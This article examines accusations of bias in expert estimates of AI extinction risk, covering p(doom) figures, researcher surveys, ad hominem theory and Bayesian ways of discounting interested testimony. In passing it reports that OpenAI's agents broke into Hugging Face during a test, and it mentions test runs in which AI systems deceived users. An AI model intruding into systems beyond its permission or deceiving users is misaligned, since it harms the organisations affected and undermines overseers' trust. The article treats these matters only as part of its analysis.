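# Accusations of advocacy bias in expert debates over AI risk estimates

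## Why estimates of AI risk raise questions about motive

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability or size of harm from artificial intelligence, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by a given date or that people permanently lose control of it. Experts' figures range from almost zero to near certainty, and experts often attribute each other's figures to money, careers, donors or ideology. Such an explanation is a bias accusation, a claim that a person holds or states a view because of a motive rather than the evidence. People make this accusation against both those who warn of catastrophe and those who play down the risk.

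In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post on X, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Less than two weeks later, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz asked why some people play the dangers up and others play them down. She wondered whether people believe what they say, and suggested that for some "it might be a marketing strategy, at least in part", though she also listed other causes, such as differing appetites for risk. Coxon was vouching for his former colleagues' sincerity and Véliz was doubting that of some forecasters, but neither remark bears on how dangerous AI is.

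### What p(doom) leaves open

In the field, a person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term does not specify which event, by what date, or under what conditions. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites his estimate alongside those of two other insiders. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent for extinction, with no date in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, provided that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Readers cannot rank the three men by pessimism from these figures, because Irving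 may have had a century in mind and Williams may think regulation likely.

Estimates of AI risk differ in the event they describe as much as in the date. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means the death of literally every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this is a demanding claim because the collapse of civilisation does not entail extinction. People live scattered across the globe, so a process that wrecks institutions would need some further mechanism to reach all the survivors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used a looser standard. New Humanist quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*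 (2026) uses a lower threshold still. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts rated 18 of 24 risks as more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses was enough to count as a catastrophe.

Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on the optimistic side, told Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that his p(doom) by 2050 was "literally zero". He also gave a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by that year, which many listeners would call doom.

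Some press accounts confuse the figures further by changing the deadline. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his phrase correctly, but the summary at the top has "this decade", and the Irish Times column gives 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 4 per cent over four, so keeping the 10 per cent but moving the deadline to 2030 more than doubles the risk claimed for those four years.

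### How far experts differ

The broadest recent figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When three versions of the question are pooled, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

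The spread of the estimates matters more here than the middle. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, with some as high as 100. The high answers also pull the mean far above the median. The previous round, in 2023, had a similar distribution. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for that round, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0 to 100.

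The survey has several limitations. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. With such a low response rate, people worried about AI may have been more or less likely to answer than those who were not. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

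Wording also affects the results. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put. The effect is far larger for dates. Respondents in 2024 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same odds on the automation of every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio also mentions a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can take a 10 per cent risk seriously and still worry more about something else from day to day.

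Estimates from other groups vary even more. The Irish Times column cites nine expert forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. It also cites a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average records of prediction, and other experts, who put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 per cent. New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks an asteroid strike is more likely than AI doom. Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate near 50 per cent before it began, but they had chosen to attend, so their estimates are weak evidence of what other people think.

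### Why nobody can score the estimates yet

The usual way to resolve disagreement among forecasters is to score their predictions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and its failure to happen would barely show whose forecast was more accurate.

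Humanity's survival over a decade would be only weak evidence for a low estimate of extinction risk over a high one. Suppose Anna gives extinction within ten years a 10 per cent chance, Ben gives it 0.5 per cent, and humanity survives. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. Anna gave survival a 90 per cent chance and Ben gave it 99.5 per cent, so the ratio is 99.5/90, or about 1.1. A listener who began with even odds between them would end the decade at roughly 52.5 to 47.5 in Ben's favour.

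On other questions, forecasters can earn trust through a track record of hundreds of forecasts checked against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that experts on advanced AI have no such record on the question that matters most. It describes a "moving horizon" in a small set of older predictions, which tended to place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. Experts also disagree sharply about events that can eventually be checked. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

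One way around the difficulty is to forecast smaller harms. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI causing a loss of the largest size below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. People will be able to see whether the smaller disasters happen, but it is hard to know whether skill at predicting them carries over to the largest.

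In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction by AI. A forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic, they write, with a record of similar cases, as insurers do for car crashes, or with a well-tested theory that yields the number. Without either, the forecaster can offer personal judgement, which deserves weight if it has proved accurate before. In their view, extinction by AI has no agreed set of similar cases and no such theory, and nobody has a record of predicting it. Governments must also choose which dangers to address, they argue, and do not plan much around possibilities such as alien invasion. They concede that once there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

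*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, though it does not address them directly. It argues that even a 1 per cent chance that people will within a decade build something humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This answers anyone who wants a precise probability before acting. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the 1 per cent is itself an estimate whose accuracy nobody can check, and a critic can ask why it is not a hundredth of that. The argument does shift the dispute from the accuracy of a number to the reasons for assuming a minimum risk and how burdensome the precautions are. Funding research on a 1 per cent risk is much easier to defend than halting an industry because of it.

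### From the estimate to the person

Hanania asks what a layman should do with a field like this. An expert consensus is usually safe to trust, but here there is none, and the layman can neither check the arguments nor wait for the result. Listeners therefore judge the speaker, asking who this person is, who pays them, and what they stand to gain.

Much of the comment in autumn 2026 focused on the people making claims about AI risk. Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off the alarm, and complained that hardly anyone had examined where the claims came from. It also quoted the linguist Emily Bender on how news coverage shapes who is seen as an expert, accepting industry figures' claims uncritically while putting critics in a "sceptics box". People who argue against regulation also have their motives questioned. New Humanist observes that Peter Thiel's early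 warning about overregulating AI was easy to dismiss because he had invested in AI companies. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that in October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, compared the part of the industry that denies the risk to tobacco and oil companies that lied about their products.

Discounting means giving a statement less weight because of who makes it. People also do the reverse, giving extra weight to reluctant testimony, which is a statement against the speaker's own interest. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. His departure is part of why audiences listen to him, but it does not explain how he reached his estimate. Hinton calls 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says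 that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Four things people mean by "biased"

People who call an expert biased may mean only that the expert has a conflict of interest, which is a financial or other stake that could sway a judgement, whether or not it has done so. Such stakes are often publicly documented. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within a fortnight in June 2026, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. Some experts point out their own conflicts of interest. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,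 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Knowing that someone has a stake in AI does not show whether it would lead them to overstate or understate the risk. One might expect a company to hide the dangers of its product. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists and rejects three theories of why a company would exaggerate them instead: to make the product look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to achieve regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern, for instance by burdening smaller rivals.

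A stronger charge is that the interest has swayed the expert's belief. The usual mechanism is motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Véliz has this in mind when she calls predictions "wishful". An expert who reasons this way is sincere, so proof of sincerity does not answer the charge. To establish it, an accuser would need some idea of what the expert would have concluded without the interest.

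An accusation of misreporting differs from the others because it claims that people say something other than what they believe. Those who call warnings about AI a marketing strategy allege that speakers state more fear than they feel. Coxon alleges the opposite about executives, who in his words "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while they admit to fear in private. Turner's comparison with tobacco is also a charge of lying, but against people who deny the risk. Private messages or testimony from colleagues could support any of these claims, but evidence of what a speaker earns could not.

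Finally, an expert or a publisher can select which evidence to show. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, released video interviews with 12 of the 22 current and former employees of leading AI labs whom it had recorded. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Even if every interviewee is honest and every quotation exact, a viewer could come away with the wrong idea of what lab employees think. In the AI Impacts survey, nearly 390 of the 1,489 respondents gave 25 per cent or more. An editor could fill a panel with them many times over, and an editor with the opposite purpose could fill one just as easily with researchers who gave 1 per cent or less.

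### Advocacy that follows belief, and belief that follows advocacy

Advocacy is publicly urging a policy or course of action, as distinct from reporting what one believes to be true. Advocacy bias is a distortion in what an expert believes, reports or selects, caused by wanting a policy or cause to succeed. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who concludes that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody will very likely campaign for a slowdown, but someone who has already joined such a campaign may come to find one in ten believable. An observer who sees only the high estimate and the policy demand can't tell which came first. The same problem arises with an optimist who opposes regulation.

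Dates can help in judging motive, and so can watching whether a person revises an estimate when the revision hurts their cause. Risk estimates are also less closely tied to policy views than accusers tend to assume. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most hopeful, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the present one and 34 per cent a slower one. On another question, 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable outcome. If similar people answered both questions, at least one in six held that estimate and did not favour slowing down.

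A researcher may also take a job or a public position because of the evidence, and then find the original estimate hard to give up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says that he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk. On his account, the job follows from the belief. A sceptic can answer that the job gives him a motive to keep believing it, and nothing in the interview shows which view is right.

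## When a motive is a reason to discount an estimate

Logic textbooks have traditionally classed an attack on a speaker as a fallacy, the *argumentum ad hominem* or argument against the person. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, gives its basic form as concluding that an assertion is unacceptable because the speaker has an objectionable character. The inference fails because a person's character does not change whether a claim is true, and a bad person can have good reasons for making it. Textbooks distinguish an abusive version, which insults the speaker, a circumstantial version, which points to a conflict of interest, and the *tu quoque* ("you too"), which points to an inconsistency, often between what speakers say and what they do. Accusations of bias about AI risk are mostly circumstantial, but some are *tu quoque* arguments, such as asking why a person who fears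 AI keeps building it.

Many argumentation theorists now think the textbook rule against ad hominem arguments is too strict. Without exceptions, the rule would mean that a forecaster's salary could never be a reason to give less weight to the forecast. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes furthest and denies that the fallacy exists.

### When the speaker asks to be believed

In *Appeals to authority*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2012) treats the personal attack as the opposite of an argument from expert opinion. Citing an expert supports a claim by pointing to a person, and attacking the expert weakens the claim in the same way. According to Scientific American, Walton considers such attacks usually fallacious but legitimate when the person's character is relevant to the issue. Aikin develops the same comparison. People accept an expert's word when they think the expert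 is competent, sincere and fair, so evidence against any of these is a reason to trust the expert less. A motive bears on sincerity and fairness, but it is not evidence of incompetence.

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, compare two cases. In one, a woman urges an acquaintance to invest in her company, and a third person objects that she is a sociopath. This objection has force because the acquaintance has no inside knowledge of the company and must rely on her word. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to give up smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes. That objection has no force because everyone already knows that smoking is harmful. AI risk is closer to the investment case, since there is no settled public knowledge to rely on instead of an expert's word.

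Pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion with rules, distinguishes fair from unfair personal attacks by their timing. Its "freedom rule" says that nobody may prevent another person from putting forward a view, so dismissing a doctor's advice at the outset because the doctor smokes breaks the rule. If someone later cites the doctor as an authority, the other side may question that authority. Garssen reports in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* that people consistently judge clear breaches of such rules unreasonable. By this standard, when a newspaper quotes a professor's p(doom) as an expert figure, critics may fairly ask about the professor's funding.

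Oaksford and Hahn reply that timing cannot be the whole explanation, because two attacks of the same type at the same stage can differ in force. If a politician moralises about the family, for example, cheating on his wife counts against him more than having once argued with her. They prefer to explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given evidence.

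Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, applied Bayes' theorem to arguments that discredit an idea by linking it to Hitler. Across three experiments, people's ratings of how convincing the argument was came close to what the theorem prescribed. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, began with the case of jurors told to ignore a witness's bad character. Their experiment used everyday arguments and found that people were extremely sensitive to whether information about a speaker's character was relevant. These results suggest that discounting a speaker is often reasonable, but they do not show that people judge motives correctly. Someone who wrongly believes that all safety researchers lie can apply the theorem correctly and still dismiss them all.

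### Testimony, argument and selection

An expert who says "I put the chance at 20 per cent" and gives no reasons is offering testimony. The listener has only the expert's judgement and honesty to go on, and a motive can weaken both. If the expert instead gives an argument the listener can inspect, she can check each step regardless of who wrote it or paid for it. As Aikin points out, an attack on the speaker cannot make a valid syllogism invalid, just as the speaker's expertise cannot make it more valid. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* adds that casting doubt on a claim that rests only on the speaker's word is a response to a statement, not to an argument.

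AI risk estimates often mix testimony with argument. Suppose a researcher gives a 50 per cent chance that companies build AI more capable than people by 2050, a 40 per cent chance that such an AI then pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a 50 per cent chance that people in that case fail to regain control. Multiplying the three gives 10 per cent. Readers can check the multiplication and consider whether the list omits a route to catastrophe or a way of preventing one. But the three inputs are the researcher's own judgements, so a motive is a reason to discount them, as with any testimony. If the researcher also publishes the evidence behind the 40 per cent, readers can assess it themselves and rely less on trust.

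Aikin allows that a speaker's character can matter even when the speaker has given an argument. A long chain of technical steps may look valid when it is not, and a layman who cannot follow it has to trust whoever wrote it. Further facts could also defeat most everyday arguments, so it is fair to ask whether the speaker looked for those facts and reported them. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, found that alleging a conflict of interest lowered agreement with a scientist's claim about as much as pointing out a flaw in the research. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that listeners' biases can make a personal attack sway them even when they recognise that it is irrelevant.

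Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every statement may be true and every inference valid. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 flips it still lands tails about 100 times, so a reporter who wants people to think it favours tails has plenty of accurate examples. If she reports 20 of them, the listener learns almost nothing about which coin she has, because she could have written the same report about a fair coin, which would have landed tails about 5,000 times.

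The same goes for an accurate list of test runs in which an AI system deceived its users, or of failed predictions of disaster. A listener should ask how many test runs or predictions there were in total, how the compiler chose among them, and whether anyone would have published the opposite result. Knowing the compiler's motive helps because it suggests which kind of example is likely to be missing.

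### How far a warning should move a listener

A motive can weaken testimony to different degrees. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to calculate the effect with the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the expert warns if the danger is real divided by the probability that the expert warns if it is not. The listener multiplies her earlier odds that the danger is real by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises her belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

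Suppose a listener gives a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 if development continues as it is. A disinterested expert warns with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so hearing the warning multiplies the listener's odds by 4. The odds are then 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

Warnings from other experts would shift her view by different amounts. One expert benefits from alarm, perhaps through a grant that depends on people taking the danger seriously. Another would warn whatever the evidence showed. A third would damage his career by warning, so a warning from him is reluctant testimony. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real expert.

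| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief if the expert does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Interested in alarm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Warns regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | (never happens) |
| Reluctant | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% | 6.4% |

The reluctant expert's warning is the most informative because he almost never raises a false alarm. His silence is weak evidence, since he stays silent about a real danger more often than not. The interested expert's warning barely changes the listener's estimate, but if he has every reason to sound the alarm and does not, she should lower it by almost two-thirds. She should ignore the expert who warns whether or not the danger is real. People find this difficult. In one of the experiments in *Disinformation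 elicits learning biases*, participants kept learning from sources they knew to be completely unreliable.

The same calculation applies to people who play the risk down. Suppose an expert with an interest in keeping the public calm offers reassurance with probability 0.9 if there is no danger and 0.7 if there is. His reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the danger only from 10 to about 8 per cent. If he offers none, her estimate rises to 25 per cent.

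### What a true accusation takes away

Suppose the listener thought the expert was disinterested and raised her estimate from 10 to 31 per cent when she heard his warning. If she then learns that he would have given the same warning whatever the evidence, she should return to 10 per cent but go no lower, because his warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. A true accusation of bias cancels the evidence but does not by itself support the opposite view. Critics who argue that the risk must be negligible because the people who warn of it are paid to do so still need a separate reason to think it negligible. The same is true of campaigners who argue that disaster must be likely because a company profits from denying it.

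An expert's warning would count against the danger if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a liar, whose statement makes its opposite more likely. Money or a cause seldom has this effect, since it usually pushes a speaker the same way whatever the facts are. A weak case can also be evidence against a claim when the speaker had every reason to make a strong one. Aikin describes how people infer that opponents who resort to insults have no better reasons, because they would have given them if they had any. If a well-funded group spent years looking for signs of danger and found only anecdotes, that would be some evidence that there was little to find. The evidence comes from the failed search, though, and the group's motive matters only because it makes a half-hearted search unlikely. Aikin also warns that partisans who draw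 such conclusions about their opponents have reason to distrust their own judgement.

Listeners seldom know whether an accusation is true. A listener who thinks the expert is equally likely to be disinterested or to have an interest in alarm can average the two rows of the table. The expert warns with probability 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.45 if it is not, so his warning raises her probability of danger to about 17 per cent. How far an accusation should change her view of the expert depends on the accuser. If he makes the same accusation against every expert who disagrees with him, honest or not, it also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

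Hahn and colleagues also show how to build the figures in the table from a judgement about the expert's reliability:

P(warning if real) = P(warning if real and expert reliable) × P(reliable) + P(warning if real and expert unreliable) × P(unreliable)

A second equation of the same form covers the case where the danger is not real. Suppose that when an expert is reliable, he follows the evidence and reports the truth. The disinterested expert's figures fit someone who is reliable six times in ten and otherwise warns half the time, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2. The interested expert's figures fit someone who is reliable only two times in ten and otherwise warns seven times in eight. People can then argue about how often an expert follows the evidence and what he tends to say the rest of the time, which is more definite than arguing about whether he is "biased".

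A partly reliable source can therefore change a belief only so far. On these assumptions, the disinterested expert's word alone cannot raise the listener's belief above 31 per cent, however strong he says his evidence is, because there is still a 40 per cent chance that he would have spoken without regard to the truth. She needs to see the evidence or hear from somebody else to go higher.

### Correcting an exaggerated figure

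Many experts give a number rather than only warning or staying silent. If the listener knows roughly how much an expert exaggerates, she can correct the number and still use it. Suppose an expert who habitually triples the odds says 30 per cent. That is odds of 3 to 7, and dividing by three gives 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent. The same method works for an expert who plays risks down. If he habitually divides the odds by three and says 1 per cent, his actual estimate is about 3 per cent.

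A consistent exaggerator is much more useful than an expert who would say 30 per cent whatever the evidence. The exaggerator's estimate still rises and falls with the evidence, like a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. An accuser who says only that an expert "has an incentive to exaggerate" has not said whether the expert's estimate responds to evidence.

The size of the exaggeration is hard to estimate. A listener could compare what the expert says in public with what they say in private, or check their past forecasts on questions that have since been settled. Without such a record, the correction is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the expert could have inflated the odds by anything from nothing to fivefold, a stated 30 per cent could stand for anything from 8 to 30 per cent. The correction also recovers only what the expert believes. If the motive has distorted the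 belief itself, the listener must allow for that separately, without discounting twice for the same distortion.

### Experts who share a motive

Agreement among many experts usually strengthens a case, but it does so less if they are all prone to the same error. Suppose that n experts give estimates with equally large errors, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means that one expert's error says nothing about another's and 1 means that their errors move together exactly. If each expert's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent experts it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be just as informative:

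effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, because even a million would count as fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 would count as about 7.

If 20 disinterested experts all warned and the listener multiplied their likelihood ratios of 4 as if they were independent, her probability would rise from 10 per cent to near certainty. If she counted them as 1.9 experts, it would rise to roughly 61 per cent. The second figure is approximate because the formula concerns averages of numerical estimates, and the correlation of 0.5 is again only an illustration.

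Experts' errors can be correlated because they share an employer, a funder or training, or because they have all read the same few papers. The formula therefore does not depend on anyone's bad faith, and it applies equally to sceptics from one university department and alarmed researchers from one laboratory. Only correlation between errors matters, so there is no reason to discount experts who agree because each has independently understood the same facts. The formula does not remove an error that all the experts make in the same direction, so the listener would also need the correction for exaggeration.

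### Scott Alexander's case against bias arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that accusations of bias are usually unproductive. He notes that everybody has biases, in several directions. People might support colonising the moon because they grew up on science fiction or because defence companies lobby for it, and they might oppose it because they dislike technology or the president who proposed it. Critics can also invent a bias by giving an opposing view an unflattering name. Someone who says that "anti-tech populism" drives the regulation of technology companies may only have renamed the wish to regulate them.

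A researcher's stake in an AI company can likewise bias an estimate in either direction. A listener cannot work out from a list of such biases how to treat the researcher's estimate, because the list contains no likelihood ratio. Opposing motives do not make the researcher neutral either. Suppose the evidence determines what the researcher says 20 per cent of the time, and each of the two motives determines it 40 per cent of the time. The researcher then warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not, so a warning raises the listener's probability that the danger is real from 10 per cent to only about 14 per cent.

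Alexander also thinks that people notice biases against their own side and overlook those in its favour. He cites a study in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other. This is a good reason to distrust one's own impression of who is biased, but either side may still be biased.

Alexander's third point is that the person with the largest stake may also know the most. When a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher seems more biased. But when King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be wrong to discount what the Jew says on the grounds that he has more to lose. Alexander finds no clear principle for when to trust the affected party more and when to trust them less. For questions of fact, the likelihood ratio provides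 one, because it reflects both knowledge and interest. Suppose an insider at an AI company has an interest in raising alarm but has also seen systems that the public has not. If he warns with probability 0.95 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not, his warning raises a listener's probability of danger from 10 to 26 per cent, while the interested expert in the table raises it only to 12.5. The ratio does not settle the expulsion example, because whether to expel a people is not a question of fact.

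Alexander's last objection is that accusations have "nowhere to go". Someone told that his background may bias him already knows his background, and his opinion still seems right to him when he examines it. This is a strong objection to using bias arguments on the person accused. It is weaker when a third person is deciding how much to rely on an expert, because she cannot know his mind and often cannot follow his reasoning. She can change how much weight she gives him even if the accusation has no effect on him.

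Alexander still accepts bias arguments when they carry surprising information, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the trial that found it effective. He also accepts them when the accuser can quantify the bias, when a less biased source is available, and between friends who trust each other. These exceptions fit the calculations well. New information changes the ratio, whereas listeners have already allowed for a motive that everybody knows about. Listeners can also correct for a measured bias, and another source may not share the first one's errors. Alexander most values looking for one's own biases, and he reads communist books to try to offset his suspected bias against communism.

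His objections are therefore reasons to ignore vague accusations and to apply sound ones evenly. An even-handed listener who discounts a safety researcher's estimate because a grant depends on AI being dangerous would also discount the estimate of an engineer whose shares depend on AI being safe. The discounts need not be equal, since one stake may be larger or have more influence on what the person says. If she finds strong motives everywhere, most testimony will count for little, so she will stay close to her starting estimate and have to rely more on arguments and data she can check.

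### Kelly on judging who is biased

The test is hard to apply evenly because a person's view of the risk affects whom they consider biased. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, as when a referee favours one team. But people need some idea of the truth to judge whether an expert's estimates depart systematically from it. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent will see bias in a colleague who keeps saying 0.1 per cent, and the colleague will see bias in return. Kelly calls attributions of bias perspectival for this reason, and he thinks it is partly rational for people's views to influence whom they call biased.

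Some accusations of bias are circular. If a critic's only evidence of a forecaster's bias is that her estimate seems too high, the critic cannot use that bias to reject the estimate. The critic needs evidence of bias that does not depend on knowing the correct estimate. Kelly's idea of symmetry, that one should treat like cases alike, can help find it. A forecaster applies a double standard if she accepts small, unreplicated studies that support her but demands replication of those that do not, and people can see this whatever they think of the risk.

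A critical review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book's definition of bias covers too much. A referee who misunderstands a rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams departs from the rules systematically, but the reviewer would call him incompetent, not biased. Similarly, people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following misleading evidence. If the reviewer is right, neither a record of wrong predictions about AI nor a habit of overrating every danger, from pandemics to asteroids, establishes bias. A listener should correct for such habits, but they are not evidence of a motive. Kelly also allows a neutral sense of the word, in which a coin can be biased without anyone being to blame, though Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one.

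Kelly agrees that good evidence of an opponent's bias can be a powerful reason to discount the opponent's position. He calls it an undercutting reason, which removes support for a view without showing the view to be false. This matches the listener's return to 10 per cent. The case is harder when each side has equally good grounds for accusing the other. Both might then have to suspend judgement or become much less confident, especially given the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself.

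Kelly thinks that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to resist this pressure. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds with the example of a blindfolded man who has an inborn sense of north but no evidence that he has it. The man points north correctly every time, but the reviewer thinks his belief is no more rational than a lucky guesser's. This dispute makes little practical difference to a layman choosing between two experts, because even if the unbiased expert is entitled to stand firm, the layman still has to find out which expert is unbiased.

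Kelly also speculates that "the rich get richer", meaning that people with accurate views tend to judge sources well and so become more accurate, while people with biased views tend to trust the wrong sources and become less accurate. If so, someone who starts with a badly mistaken estimate of AI risk cannot rely on their sense of who is biased to correct it, because the mistake has already shaped that sense.

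## The accusations made in the AI risk debate, tested one by one

Anyone who accuses an expert of bias needs evidence that people can assess without already knowing how dangerous AI is. Five questions help to find it:

- Do people without the interest hold the same view?
- Did the expert hold the view before acquiring the interest?
- Does the expert pay a cost for stating it?
- Would the interest lead one to expect this view and not its opposite?
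- Does something other than motive explain the disagreement better?

If academics with no shares in AI companies worry about AI risk as much as company staff do, the shares are probably not what makes the staff worry. This kind of comparison can mislead, because people without one interest may have another that leads them to the same view, and somebody may adopt a view early in the hope of profiting later. It can also only help explain why people hold a view, not show whether the view is true.

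### Danger as a selling point

The most familiar accusation against people who warn about AI risk is that they use fear to sell their products. It spread after Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) calls this an odd stance for a man who sells AI, and finds "a method to this madness". When Amodei published a second part on 30 November, a user on X retitled the first "We Must Regulate My Competition".

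Scott Alexander had replied to such critics in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He summarizes their accusation as the idea that an AI clever enough to kill everybody must also be clever enough to be useful in an office. He answers that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

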